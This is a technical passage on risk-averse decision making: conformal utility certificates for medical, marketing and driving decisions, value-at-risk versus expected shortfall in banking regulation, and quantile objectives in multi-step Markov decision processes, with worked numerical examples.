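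The earlier construction translates this policy into sets by assigning each patient the diagnoses under which the promise holds. The first half get {Normal}, and the second half get all four diagnoses. But the max-min rule assigns tests to the second half, so only the first half remain in the No Action group, and 10% of their certificates fail. No other sets would work, because only {Normal} leads to No Action, and it covers just 90% of these patients.

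Losing this particular policy matters little, since it leaves half of the patients with a worthless guarantee when tests would have guaranteed them 4. The loss is more serious in the earlier example of the specialised treatment.

### One threshold per action

Where RAC has a single payment β for coverage, Zhu and colleagues use a separate number λ for each action. Each patient gets the coverage t that maximises

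θ(x, t) + λ_a × (t − (1 − α)),

where θ(x, t) is the best certificate at that coverage and a is the action that attains it. An action earns a bonus for patients whose coverage is above 1 − α and pays a penalty for patients whose coverage is below it.

Suppose α = 0.05, half of the patients have the mostly normal X-ray, and the other half are healthy with probability 0.98. If everyone goes home with the set {Normal}, coverage is only 94%. Let λ be the weight on coverage for No Action, and set the weight for tests to zero. For the first half, No Action scores 10 − 0.05λ and tests score 4, so tests score higher once λ exceeds 120. For the second half, No Action scores 10 + 0.03λ, so these patients go home at any λ. Raising λ above 120 therefore removes only the riskier patients from the group sent home.

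To choose these numbers from data, the method scores each calibration case by the lowest λ_a at which the case's set contains the true diagnosis. It then minimises the pinball loss, which adds 1 − α for every unit by which λ_a falls below the score and α for every unit by which λ_a exceeds it. At α = 0.05, the loss penalises a shortfall 19 times as heavily as an equal overshoot, so the best λ_a is high enough for about 95% of the scores. If the groups were fixed, this would amount to a separate conformal calibration for each action.

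Since the groups are not fixed, the algorithm adjusts the thresholds in small steps:

1. Work out which action each case receives under the current thresholds.
2. Raise λ_a if coverage among the cases that receive action a is below 1 − α, and lower it if coverage is above.
3. Repeat until the thresholds settle.

As in RAC, the algorithm does this once for each diagnosis the new patient might have, and the final set contains the diagnoses that pass.

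The theorem that Zhu and colleagues state is similar to the one for overlapping groups. Among the patients who receive action a, coverage is at least 1 − α if the cases are exchangeable. If the cases are also independent and their scores do not tie, coverage is at most

1 − α + (number of actions) / ((n + 1) × Pr[action a]).

The X-ray experiment had roughly 2,100 calibration images. The excess over 95% is at most 0.2 percentage points for an action that 91% of patients receive. For an action that only 2.7% receive, the formula allows an excess of almost 7 points. That is more than the 5 points between 95% and 100%, so the upper limit rules nothing out for actions this rare.

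The published proof of the lower limit has a gap. The proof controls coverage among the patients assigned to each action by thresholds fitted with the new patient's true diagnosis. But the theorem concerns the action that the max-min rule picks from the final set, which combines diagnoses that passed under different thresholds. The two actions can differ, and the proof does not account for this. The proof also assumes that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, although the loss can jump when a case switches actions.

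A hospital that needs a rigorous guarantee could set its policy using one part of the data and calibrate each action's certificates on another part. The groups would then be fixed in advance, so Vovk's result would apply, but each step would have less data.

### What the action-conditional method chose

In Zhu and colleagues' X-ray test at α = 0.05, averaged over 40 random seeds, the action-conditional method was the only one with valid coverage for every action. Its average certificate was slightly below RAC's and above those of the two standard conformal scores. The following breakdown covers 4,234 test patients, and seems to come from a single split of the data:

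| Method | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditional | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% | 3.373 |
| RAC | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% | 3.252 |
| One minus probability | 4.72% | 0.14% | 0% | 95.13% | 2.468 |
| Cumulative probability | 12.45% | 0.52% | 0% | 87.03% | 2.419 |
| Best response | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% | none |

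The action-conditional method quarantined 115 patients. Critical errors fell from 3.99% of patients under RAC to 0.35%. If all these errors were sick patients sent home, they made up 13% of the patients RAC sent home and 7% of those the action-conditional method sent home. The 7% exceeds the permitted 5%, but the difference could be due to chance, since it means about 15 of 206 patients when about 10 were allowed.

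Much of the improvement therefore came from testing over nine in ten people and sending far fewer home. Testing everyone would have avoided all these errors.

The sets also do little to narrow down the diagnosis. They contain 3.37 of the four labels on average, so the sets for at least 37% of patients must contain all four. They are only 3.7% larger than RAC's, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the stronger guarantee does not make the method overly cautious. But RAC's sets already contained most of the labels, so they had little room to grow. Even at α = 0.10, the action-conditional sets contained 2.96 labels on average. A sharper model would allow a better test of how much the stronger guarantee enlarges the sets.

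Two further tests gave similar results. With up to ten actions and a utility table extended by hand, the new method's critical error rate was 0.21% to 0.35%, compared with 3.35% to 4.70% for RAC. On the film ratings, the method had valid coverage for both actions, recommending a film and not recommending it, and its average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

### When the outcome depends on the action

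When the outcome depends on the treatment, each treatment a has its own outcome Y(a) and its own set C(x, a). As explained earlier, coverage must then hold for the treatment that the max-min rule selects. Zheng and Jin call this policy-coupled coverage:

Pr[Y(a*(X)) ∈ C(X, a*(X))] ≥ 1 − α,

where a*(x) is the action that the max-min rule selects from the sets. One could demand more, namely that the sets cover the outcome under every possible policy. Zheng and Jin prove that the best average certificate is the same under both requirements, so the stricter one costs nothing if the hospital can find the best sets.

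The method learns from past records, which show only the outcome of the action taken. It assumes that the records are independent and that new patients come from the same population. It also assumes that past actions were chosen with known probabilities π(a | x) that depended only on the recorded observation X, and that every action the new policy selects had some chance of being chosen before. Randomised trials meet these conditions by design, but hospital records often do not, because doctors respond to things they never write down.

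The method has two main stages, learning a policy and then calibrating it, and splits the data into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a model of the outcomes of each action.
2. On the second part, find the β at which the model's average coverage reaches 1 − α, and fix the policy that results.
3. From the third part, keep only the records in which the past action matches the one the policy would choose, and weight each by 1/π(a | x).
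4. Find the lowest β at which the certificates hold for a weighted share of at least 1 − α, counting the new patient as a failure.

The weights matter because the matching records are not a representative sample of patients. Suppose that the policy gives a drug to everyone, and that doctors used to give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Out of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases, 800 severe and 200 mild records match the policy. If the certificates hold for 98% of severe cases and 85% of mild ones, they hold for 95.4% of the matching records, which appears to meet the 95% target at α = 0.05. But they hold for only 91.5% of all patients. Weighting each severe record by 1.25 and each mild record by 5 restores the original balance and gives the correct 91.5%.

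The last step changes β, which could change which action the max-min rule selects and bring back the circularity. To prevent this, Zheng and Jin build the chosen action's set so that its worst utility is at least as high as any other action's. Adjusting β then changes the certificate but leaves the policy fixed. They prove that the final sets have policy-coupled coverage of at least 1 − α, even if the outcome model is poor. If the hospital has to estimate the probabilities π, the guarantee becomes approximate. The guarantee covers a single decision, whereas over many steps a new policy would also change which situations arise later.

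In the simulation, Zheng and Jin used 30,000 records, repeated the experiment 20 times, and varied α from 0.02 to 0.20. Their method had to estimate π, but its coverage stayed close to the target and its average certificate was the highest. A baseline that fitted its models to more data but skipped the calibration missed the target and gave the lowest certificates.

In the email experiment, the shop had randomly sent an email to two thirds of its customers. The utilities were:

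| Action | Customer visits the website | Customer does not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Send nothing | 0.25 | 0.40 |

At low α, Zheng and Jin's method beat RAC mainly by ruling out a visit more often for customers who got no email, which raised their certificate from 0.25 to 0.40. At higher α, it did better by sending more emails, nearly all with a certificate of 0.90.

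That certificate holds only if the customer visits the website. Few people respond to a typical marketing email, so many of these certificates probably failed. The guarantee can still hold because it averages over all customers, and the certificates of those who got no email can offset these failures. To make its certificates for emailed customers reliable, a shop would also need the action-conditional constraint. Since the policy is fixed before calibration, the shop could calibrate separately on the customers who receive an email. It could then certify 0.90 for all of them only if at least a share 1 − α of them visit.

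## What happens in the cases that the guarantee leaves out?

A certificate at α = 0.05 puts no limit on how bad the other 5% of cases can be. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn illustrated the danger in 2008 with a bet on seven coin tosses. The bettor loses $12,700 if all seven land heads, and otherwise wins $100. The probability of seven heads is 1/128, so the average result is zero.

At α = 0.01 the VaR of this bet is $100, because the probability of losing is only 0.78%. A VaR maximiser would therefore take the bet, and would prefer one a thousand times larger, which has a VaR of $100,000 but can lose $12.7 million. CVaR at the same level is −$9,900 for the small bet and −$9.9 million for the large one, so a CVaR maximiser would decline both.

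People with a VaR target can gain by moving losses into the cases that VaR ignores. For example, someone who sells insurance against rare disasters nearly always keeps the premium and reports a good VaR. The former trader Nassim Taleb warned in 1997 that traders would exploit the measure in such ways.

### One loan or many

VaR can also discourage diversification. Suppose that a loan fails with probability 4%, that a failed loan loses 70% of its value, and that loans fail independently. Ignoring interest, an investor with $200 can lend it all to one borrower or divide it:

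| How the $200 is lent | Average result | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan of $200 | −$5.60 | $0 | −$112 |
| Two loans of $100 | −$5.60 | −$70 | −$72 |
| 100 loans of $2 | −$5.60 | −$9.80 | −$12 |

A single loan fails 4% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold, so its VaR includes no loss. With two independent loans, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR includes the loss of one loan. A VaR maximiser therefore lends everything to one borrower, even when it could make 100 small loans and a single failure among them would cost $140. A CVaR maximiser spreads the money as widely as possible.

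The same arithmetic undermines risk limits inside a bank. If two trading desks each hold one of the $100 loans, both can correctly report a value-at-risk of zero at the 5% level, even though the bank's value-at-risk at that level is $70.

The example works because the probability of failure is just below α. The problem does not arise when results are jointly normal, because a portfolio's VaR at α = 0.05 is then its mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The objection therefore matters most for loans, insurance and other risks with rare, large losses.

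### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For a measure V that assigns higher values to better results, they are:

- monotonicity: if A is at least as good as B in every case, V(A) is at least V(B);
- translation invariance: adding a certain $10 to the result raises V by 10;
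- positive homogeneity: doubling every result doubles V;
- subadditivity of risk: V(A + B) is at least V(A) + V(B), so combining two positions never creates extra risk.

VaR has the first three properties, but the two loans violate the fourth, since −70 is less than 0 + 0.

CVaR has all four properties. The fourth holds because CVaR is the lowest average that any set of cases with total probability α can have. The average of A over the set that is worst for A + B is therefore at least the CVaR of A, and the same is true of B. These two averages add up to the CVaR of A + B, so the CVaR of A + B is at least the sum of the separate CVaRs. EVaR is coherent too.

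The fourth property makes sense only if results can be added, as money can. Adding the utilities of two X-ray patients assumes that the size of the gap between 4 and 10 is meaningful, and the case for quantiles was strongest where it isn't. Under Chambers's theorem, a decision maker who insists on using only the ranking of results can use only quantiles, and of these only the worst case, at α = 0, is coherent in general. The choice between VaR and CVaR therefore depends partly on whether the decision maker trusts the scale of the utilities.

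Some actuaries doubt the fourth property even for money. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that when a regulator sets capital with a subadditive measure, a merger can increase the shortfall, the part of the losses that capital doesn't cover. Suppose that two banks each hold one $100 loan, that each loan now fails with probability 5%, and that capital must equal the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Each bank holds $70, the full loss on a failed loan, so it can always pay. If the banks merge, their combined requirement falls from $140 to $73.50, and if both loans fail, the creditors lose $66.50.

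The paper then defends VaR, at a specified confidence level, as the most efficient capital requirement that satisfies an added condition. But the choice of confidence level matters a great deal. In the example, VaR at α = 0.05 would require no capital from the separate banks, leaving an average uncovered loss of $7, compared with about 17 cents for the merged bank under CVaR.

### Bank regulation

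In May 2012, regulators proposed replacing VaR with CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, in the rules that decide how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee adopted the change in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), citing a more prudent treatment of "tail risk" in periods of market stress.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks must compute expected shortfall every day at the 97.5% level, which is α = 0.025 here. They must also calibrate it to the worst 12 months for their portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. The old rules used VaR at 99%. For normally distributed results, the two measures are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The difference grows when tails are heavier. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of market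 returns, expected shortfall is about 11% larger.

The rules give banks only part of the diversification benefit that a coherent measure would allow. A bank computes expected shortfall for its whole portfolio, then separately for each class of risk, such as interest rates or shares, and adds up the separate figures. The requirement is the average of the whole-portfolio figure and this sum. If two classes each have an expected shortfall of $100 million and the combined portfolio has one of $140 million, the bank needs (140 + 200)/2 = $170 million.

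VaR is still used in banking. Regulators kept it for back-testing, which compares a bank's forecasts with its later results. According to *In-depth introduction*, some observers find this combination odd. The capital rules are also changing slowly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026), the UK has delayed its new rules for internal models to January 2028, and banks may keep using their existing models during 2027. The European Commission (2026) notes that the United States consulted again on its own version in March 2026. The Commission has also consulted on temporary amendments to soften the effect on European banks.

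### Replies for value-at-risk

VaR is easier to estimate when tails are heavy. Suppose that losses follow a power law, so that a loss exceeds x with probability x^(−k) for every x above 1. The loss limit that holds with probability 1 − α is then α^(−1/k), and the average loss beyond it is k/(k − 1) times as large. At α = 0.05:

| Tail exponent k | Loss limit (VaR) | Average loss in the worst 5% (CVaR) |
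|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.1 | 73 |
| 1.1 | 15.2 | 168 |
| 1.0 | 20 | infinite |

An analyst who can't tell a tail exponent of 1.2 from one of 1.1 knows the VaR to within about a quarter, but may be wrong about the CVaR by a factor of more than two. Critics can answer that this instability reflects a real danger that VaR leaves out. Both points are correct, because CVaR measures something more important but often can't be estimated reliably from the data.

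VaR forecasts are easier to score as well. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best average score only to forecasters who report it correctly. Squared error does this for the mean, and under mild conditions the pinball loss does it for a quantile. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule does it for CVaR. Two gambles at α = 0.05 show why:

- A yields 4 for certain.
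- B yields 0 with probability 0.03, and 10 otherwise.

Gambles A and B both have a CVaR of 4, since the worst 5% of B averages (0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 10)/0.05. If a suitable scoring rule existed, a report of 4 would therefore get the best average score for either gamble. If a fair coin decides which gamble to play, the average score of any report is halfway between its scores for A and B, so 4 would again be the best report. But the worst 5% of the combined gamble consists of 1.5% at 0 and 3.5% at 4, so its CVaR is 2.8.

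VaR is simpler to back-test than expected shortfall (CVaR), because the test only involves counting. A bank's losses should exceed a valid 99% VaR on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. In 2013, *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reported the mathematician Paul Embrechts's view that regulators should keep VaR because nobody could properly back-test CVaR. Later work has weakened this objection considerably. Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasts, while testing a single forecast requires less, and they constructed tests for CVaR. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that scoring rules exist for VaR and CVaR reported together.

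### From a certificate to an average

A decision maker can use the certificate to learn about the average utility or the worst cases only if the utility has a known floor, a level below which it can never fall. Data alone cannot establish that floor, because a sample can easily miss a rare disaster. For example, a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000 is absent from a sample of 1,000 cases about 90% of the time. If there is no limit to how bad the disaster can be, it can make the average utility arbitrarily low.

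The earlier bound on the average, (1 − α)ν for a certificate ν, assumed a floor of 0. For any floor it becomes

average utility ≥ (1 − α)ν + α × floor.

CVaR at a larger level α′ has a similar bound. Of the worst α′ share of cases, at most α fall below ν, and these are no lower than the floor. The others yield at least ν. Therefore

CVaR at level α′ ≥ [α × floor + (α′ − α)ν] / α′.

No better bound is possible, because a utility that equals the floor with probability α and ν otherwise attains both limits exactly. For a certificate of 4 at α = 0.01, they are:

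| Quantity | Lower bound, floor 0 | Lower bound, floor −100 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.01 | 0 | −100 |
| CVaR at 0.02 | 2 | −48 |
| CVaR at 0.05 | 3.2 | −16.8 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | 3.6 | −6.4 |
| Average | 3.96 | 2.96 |

The certificate gives no bound on CVaR at its own level beyond the floor. Someone who cares about the worst 5% of outcomes should therefore ask for a certificate at a stricter level, such as 1%. That takes more data because split conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration cases at the 1% level, compared with 19 at 5%. If the floor is −100, even the stricter certificate is a poor guide to the worst 5%.

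The bound on the average needs a correction when certificates differ between patients and hold only on average. The failures may then fall on the patients with the highest certificates, so the safe bound is

average utility ≥ average certificate − α × (highest certificate − floor).

Suppose half of the patients have a certificate of 4 and half have one of 10, with α = 0.05 and a floor of 0. Multiplying the average certificate of 7 by 0.95 gives 6.65, but if every failure occurs in a patient who has a certificate of 10, the average utility can be as low as 7 − 0.05 × 10 = 6.5.

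### Certificates at several levels

CVaR is an average of quantiles, so certificates at several levels bound it more tightly than a certificate at one level. Suppose an action has certificates of 4, 6, 7 and 8 at the levels 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the floor is 0. The worst 1% of cases yield at least 0, the next 1% at least 4, and the following three 1% slices at least 6, 7 and 8. CVaR at 5% is therefore at least (0 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 8)/5 = 5, compared with 3.2 from the first certificate alone.

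Certificates can be combined into a bound on CVaR only if they all belong to the same action. In the X-ray example, the best action changes from tests at α = 0.05 to No Action at α = 0.10, so combining the certificates for the best action at each level doesn't bound the CVaR of either action. A hospital that wants such a bound must settle on one policy first.

A bound on CVaR estimated from data must also allow for errors at all levels at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits these errors together. With n independent cases and 95% confidence, the true share of cases below any level exceeds the observed share by at most √(ln 20 / (2n)). For 1,000 cases this is 3.9 percentage points. The resulting bound on CVaR at 5% has to assume the lowest possible outcome for 3.9 of the worst 5 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless.

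Methods that focus on the tail do much better. With the same confidence, at most 0.3% of cases fall below the lowest of the 1,000 observed utilities. Snell, Zollo and colleagues used this kind of information in *Quantile Risk Control* (2022). They sort the observed losses, compute limits that with high probability hold for all the sorted values at once, and can choose limits that are tightest for the worst cases. These limits bound the whole quantile curve, and hence the mean, VaR, CVaR and any other weighted average of quantiles. The same group later extended the approach to measures of how unequally losses fall on different people.

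A second route avoids quantile curves. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is the highest value, over all targets t, of

t − (average shortfall below t) / α.

For No Action at α = 0.10 and a target of 10, the average shortfall is 0.07 × 10 + 0.03 × 9 = 0.97, so the expression gives 10 − 9.7 = 0.3, the CVaR computed earlier. Any other fixed target gives a valid lower bound, perhaps a weaker one. An analyst therefore only has to bound the average shortfall, which can be done with calibration data if the shortfall has known limits. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, the 2026 paper that restated the certificate problem for losses, uses a family of measures built in this way, including CVaR. The floor is still needed, because without it the shortfall has no upper limit.

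### A rule that counts the outcomes outside the set

All these bounds describe an action after someone has chosen it. Wang and Dobriban change the choice itself. Written for losses, the formula behind their rule is

worst expected loss = worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive.

To see when this matters, they turn the X-ray utilities into losses by subtracting them from 10, and then make the severe errors ten times as costly:

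| Diagnosis | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung Opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the set is {Normal}. No Action has a loss of 0 if the patient's true condition is in the set and up to 100 if it isn't, so its worst expected loss is 100α. Additional Testing has a loss of 6 if the condition is in the set and at most 3 if it isn't, so its worst expected loss is 6. At α = 0.05, No Action has the lower worst expected loss (5 against 6), so the rule chooses it. At α = 0.10, the losses are 10 and 6, so the rule chooses Additional Testing. The rule switches at α = 0.06, whereas the max-min rule chooses No Action at every α.

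A larger α thus makes this rule more cautious, since more probability may lie outside the set, whereas it lets a VaR maximiser take more risk. With the original losses, No Action would score 10α and the switch would come only at α = 0.6, so the two rules would give the same action for {Normal} at any level that a hospital would use.

The formula also changes which sets are best. For a given coverage t, Wang and Dobriban pick the action that minimises

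t × (the loss limit that holds with probability t) + (1 − t) × (the largest loss the action can ever cause).

The patient with the mostly normal X-ray is healthy with probability 0.90. At t = 0.90 with the tenfold penalties, No Action scores 0.10 × 100 = 10 and Additional Testing scores 6. The best set therefore contains all four diagnoses, and the doctor orders tests. With the original penalties, No Action scores only 1, and the best set is {Normal}. The risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP) algorithm computes such sets from a model's probabilities and then calibrates them as RAC does.

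ROCP's sets have valid coverage on average over patients, but the formula for the worst expected loss requires coverage for each kind of patient. The reported figure is therefore a useful guide for choosing actions, but not a guaranteed limit. Suppose that α = 0.05, that half of the patients receive {Normal} and that the other half receive all four diagnoses. With the tenfold penalties, the formula gives 5 for the first half and 6 for the second, an average of 5.5. If all the misses fall on the first half, one in ten of these patients is sick, and the average loss from sending this half home is 10. The overall average loss can then reach 8.

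### Results on X-rays and driving scenes

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the same data and network and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They counted a critical mistake whenever the chosen action was the worst one for the patient's true diagnosis.

With the original losses, ROCP and RAC barely differed. Their worst expected losses were close at every α, and ROCP had a slightly higher average actual loss but made fewer critical mistakes. Applying the two decision rules to the same standard conformal sets gave nearly identical results. Best response again had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes.

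With the tenfold penalties, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while ROCP's stayed stable and came close to that of best response. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes. For α of 0.05 or more, its decision rule improved on max-min even when both used the same standard conformal sets. It makes sense that best response did well, because it also accounts for the new penalties. If COVID-19 is the only possible illness, best response now sends a patient home only when the forecast probability of Normal is above about 94%.

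The second experiment used photographs from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. Each scene has three possible hazards: a person or vehicle close ahead, a vehicle close on the left, and a vehicle close on the right. An off-the-shelf object detector supplied the probabilities. The actions were to keep going, stop, move left, or move right. The penalty was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping when the road ahead was clear, 2 for stopping when it was blocked, and 3 for moving aside, plus 2 if the move was unnecessary.

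ROCP matched or beat every other method on worst expected loss and actual loss at all levels of α. On the standard conformal sets, its decision rule did better than the max-min rule once α reached 0.03. RAC's actual loss began to rise at about the same value of α.

The losses suggest a reason. Suppose the set includes outcomes with and without something ahead, but the left side is clear in all of them. Within the set, the loss is at most 5 for moving left and at most 6 for stopping, so max-min chooses to move left. A vehicle on the left would raise the loss from that move to 65. Wang and Dobriban's rule scores moving left at 5 + 60α, so it stops instead whenever α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. They call the experiment a toy, since it uses single photographs and ignores speed and everything after the first move.

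## How is value-at-risk maximised over many steps?

The driving experiment ended after a single move, but drivers, doctors and investors usually choose again once they see how the last choice turned out. Suppose that they know the transition probabilities of their MDP. If they wanted the highest average return, they could find the best policy by dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards. The value v(s) of a state s is then

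v(s) = max over a of E[reward + v(next state)].

This equation works because averages have two properties that quantiles lack. The average return is the sum of the average rewards, and a policy that maximises the average return from every later state is always part of the best overall plan.

The two loans showed that quantiles do not add up, and over many steps the error can go either way. Suppose that each of 20 steps pays 1, or fails and pays 0, independently of the others. At α = 0.05:

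| Chance that a step fails | VaR of one step | Sum over 20 steps | VaR of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 6% | 0 | 0 | 17 |

With a 4% chance of failure, the sum is 20, which is too high because the return reaches 20 only 44% of the time. With a 6% chance, the sum is 0, even though the return almost always reaches 17.

### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose an agent gets 10 with probability 0.6. Otherwise it must choose between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The agent maximises VaR at α = 0.05.

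Before anything happens, a plan to take the gamble leads to 0 with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This is within the permitted 5%, so the plan has a VaR of 10. A plan to take the sure 6 has a VaR of 6, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the choice, the chance of getting 0 is 10%, which is above 5%, so the gamble's VaR is 0 and the agent prefers the sure 6.

This is the same reversal as in the independence objection, where a coin toss changed the preferred gamble. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, define time consistency in a way that rules it out. If two streams of rewards are identical up to some time, and a measure ranks one at least as high as the other from that time on, whatever has happened so far, then it must also rank that stream at least as high at the start. VaR violates this condition in the example because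 it ranks the gamble higher at the start, even though it ranks the sure 6 higher at the choice and the two plans tie if the choice never arises.

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) proves that a weaker form of consistency holds. If one policy has a higher quantile than another at every risk level, from every possible first state, it also has a higher quantile overall. The sure 6 does not meet this condition, because it beats the gamble only at risk levels below 0.10. A decision maker therefore has to keep track of many risk levels, even to maximise the quantile at one.

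### Judging the return once or at every step

There are two common ways to define the goal. A static objective applies the quantile once, to the whole return. A nested objective applies it at every step, working backwards:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_α[reward + v(next state)].

In the example, the nested value of the choice is 6. Seen from the start, the agent will have 10 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, so the nested value of the whole problem is also 6. An agent with a static objective can get 10, but only if it sticks to its plan:

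| Agent | Value announced at the start | Action at the choice | Probability of reaching that value | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, keeps its plan | 10 | Gamble | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Static, plans again at the choice | 10 | Sure 6 | 0.60 | 8.4 |
| Nested | 6 | Sure 6 | 1 | 8.4 |

Replanning is the worst of these, because the agent promises 10 but breaks the promise 40% of the time. Haskell and colleagues mention portfolio problems in which researchers used game theory to find a policy that the investor will not want to abandon. In the example above, an agent using this approach would foresee its later choice and promise only 6.

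With the nested objective, the agent never has a reason to change its plan, and the recursion needs no states beyond the original ones. But the nested value is a poor guide to the return. In the 20-step example, it is the sum of the one-step quantiles, so it is 20 when each step fails 4% of the time and 0 when each fails 6% of the time. It is therefore not a utility certificate for the return. Haskell and colleagues also report the criticism that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, because the decision maker must specify a one-step measure for every period and state.

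Under the static objective, a decision maker knows exactly what they get, but they must commit to the plan. If a hospital promises that 95% of its courses of treatment will reach a stated result, a doctor who reconsiders halfway through may break that promise. A written protocol or software could prevent this. A patient who has already had bad luck may still object to a 10% chance of the worst result, and won't be comforted that luckier patients needed none of the permitted failures. The static objective suits someone who answers for the overall failure rate much better than someone who must justify each decision as it comes.

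### Adding the remaining target to the state

In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) maximise the static objective by replacing the quantile with a probability. For each target λ, they look for the policy least likely to miss it, then find the highest target that the agent misses with probability at most α.

For a fixed target, this is Roy's safety-first rule. Since that rule is a case of expected utility, ordinary dynamic programming works again, provided that the agent keeps track of how much it still needs. Let m(s, λ) be the lowest possible probability of missing the target from state s when the remaining target is λ. Then

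m(s, λ) = min over a of the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × m(s′, λ − r),

where r is the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a. After the last step, m is 1 if some of the target remains and 0 otherwise. The best VaR is the largest λ for which m is at most α at the start.

The possible returns in the example are 0, 6 and 10. An agent can always be sure of at least 0, which leaves two targets to check:

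| Target | Chance of missing it with the sure 6 | With the gamble | Best action | Chance of missing it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 | Sure 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | Gamble | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

At α = 0.05, the agent can aim for 10, so it plans to gamble. At α = 0.03, it can aim for only 6, so it takes the sure 6.

The best action can depend on rewards that the agent has already collected. Suppose the unlucky branch pays 4 on the way to the choice. An agent aiming for 10 then needs only 6 more, so it takes the sure 6. If its policy used only the current state, its action could not depend on whether it had collected that 4. Xia and Pan prove that the agent can choose optimally using only the current state and the remaining target, without randomising.

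Their paper uses the lower quantile, which counts a return equal to the target as a miss. The optimal policy is then the solution for the next-lower possible return, rather than for the optimal value. With the upper quantile, solving for the optimal value gives the policy directly.

Instead of trying every target, Xia and Pan improve a policy step by step:

1. Start with any policy and compute its VaR.
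2. Find the policy with the lowest probability of ending at or below that value.
3. If this probability is below α, the new policy has a higher VaR. Return to the second step with the new value.
4. Otherwise, stop, because no policy has a higher VaR.

An agent that starts with the sure 6 has a VaR of 6. The gamble ends at or below 6 with probability only 0.04, so the agent switches to the gamble, which has a VaR of 10. No policy can have a VaR above 10, so the search stops.

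### The quantile of a single reward in the long run

Xia and Pan also study an easier objective, the quantile of a single step's reward once the system has settled into a steady pattern. Rewards don't accumulate in this objective, so the state doesn't need to include a remaining target. For each target, the agent minimises the long-run share of steps whose reward misses it, which is a standard average-reward problem.

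They applied this to a small electricity network with wind power and a battery, modelled with 1,116 states. The reward was the power sold to the main grid, with purchases counted as negative. At α = 0.1, the best policy had a VaR of −1.6, so the network bought more than 1.6 units at most 10% of the time. At α = 0.5, the VaR was −0.6.

Xia and Pan's step-by-step method is much faster than trying every target, but a binary search over targets would probably be faster still. On a random problem with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, their method took 1,349 seconds (about 22 minutes), while they estimate that solving the problem for all 951,511 targets would take 103 days. The lowest probability of missing a target never falls as the target rises, so a binary search would need to try only about 20 targets. At about nine seconds per target, the average implied by their 103-day estimate, this would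 take roughly three minutes.

### Letting the risk level change from state to state

Li and colleagues keep the quantile and let its risk level vary. They treat α as a budget of permitted failures, which the agent divides among the possible next states. Let q(s, a, α) be the best VaR at level α after taking action a in state s. Then

q(s, a, α) = max over levels α(s′) of min over s′ of [r + max over a′ of q(s′, a′, α(s′))],

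where the levels must satisfy

the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × α(s′) ≤ α.

The minimum appears because the agent can guarantee a return only if it can achieve that return in every next state that it does not ignore. It ignores a state by assigning it a level of 1, which removes that state from the minimum. After the last step, the value is 0 at every level below 1.

This resembles the way a hospital divides coverage among its patients, except that the hospital maximises the average of its certificates. Here there is only one guarantee, and the state with the lowest value limits it.

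In the example, the lucky branch always yields 10, so it needs none of the risk budget. The agent can therefore allocate the whole budget, α = 0.05, to the choice, which it reaches with probability 0.4. The risk level there is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The gamble yields 0 with probability 0.10, which is within this level, so its VaR is 10 and the agent takes it. At α = 0.03, the risk level at the choice is only 0.075, so the gamble's VaR is 0 and the agent takes the sure 6.

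The agent now keeps to its plan because it evaluates the gamble at the 12.5% level instead of the 5% level. How much risk it accepts at that choice depends on what might have happened earlier. Li and colleagues point out that the level falls after good results, making the agent more cautious, and rises after bad ones, making it bolder.

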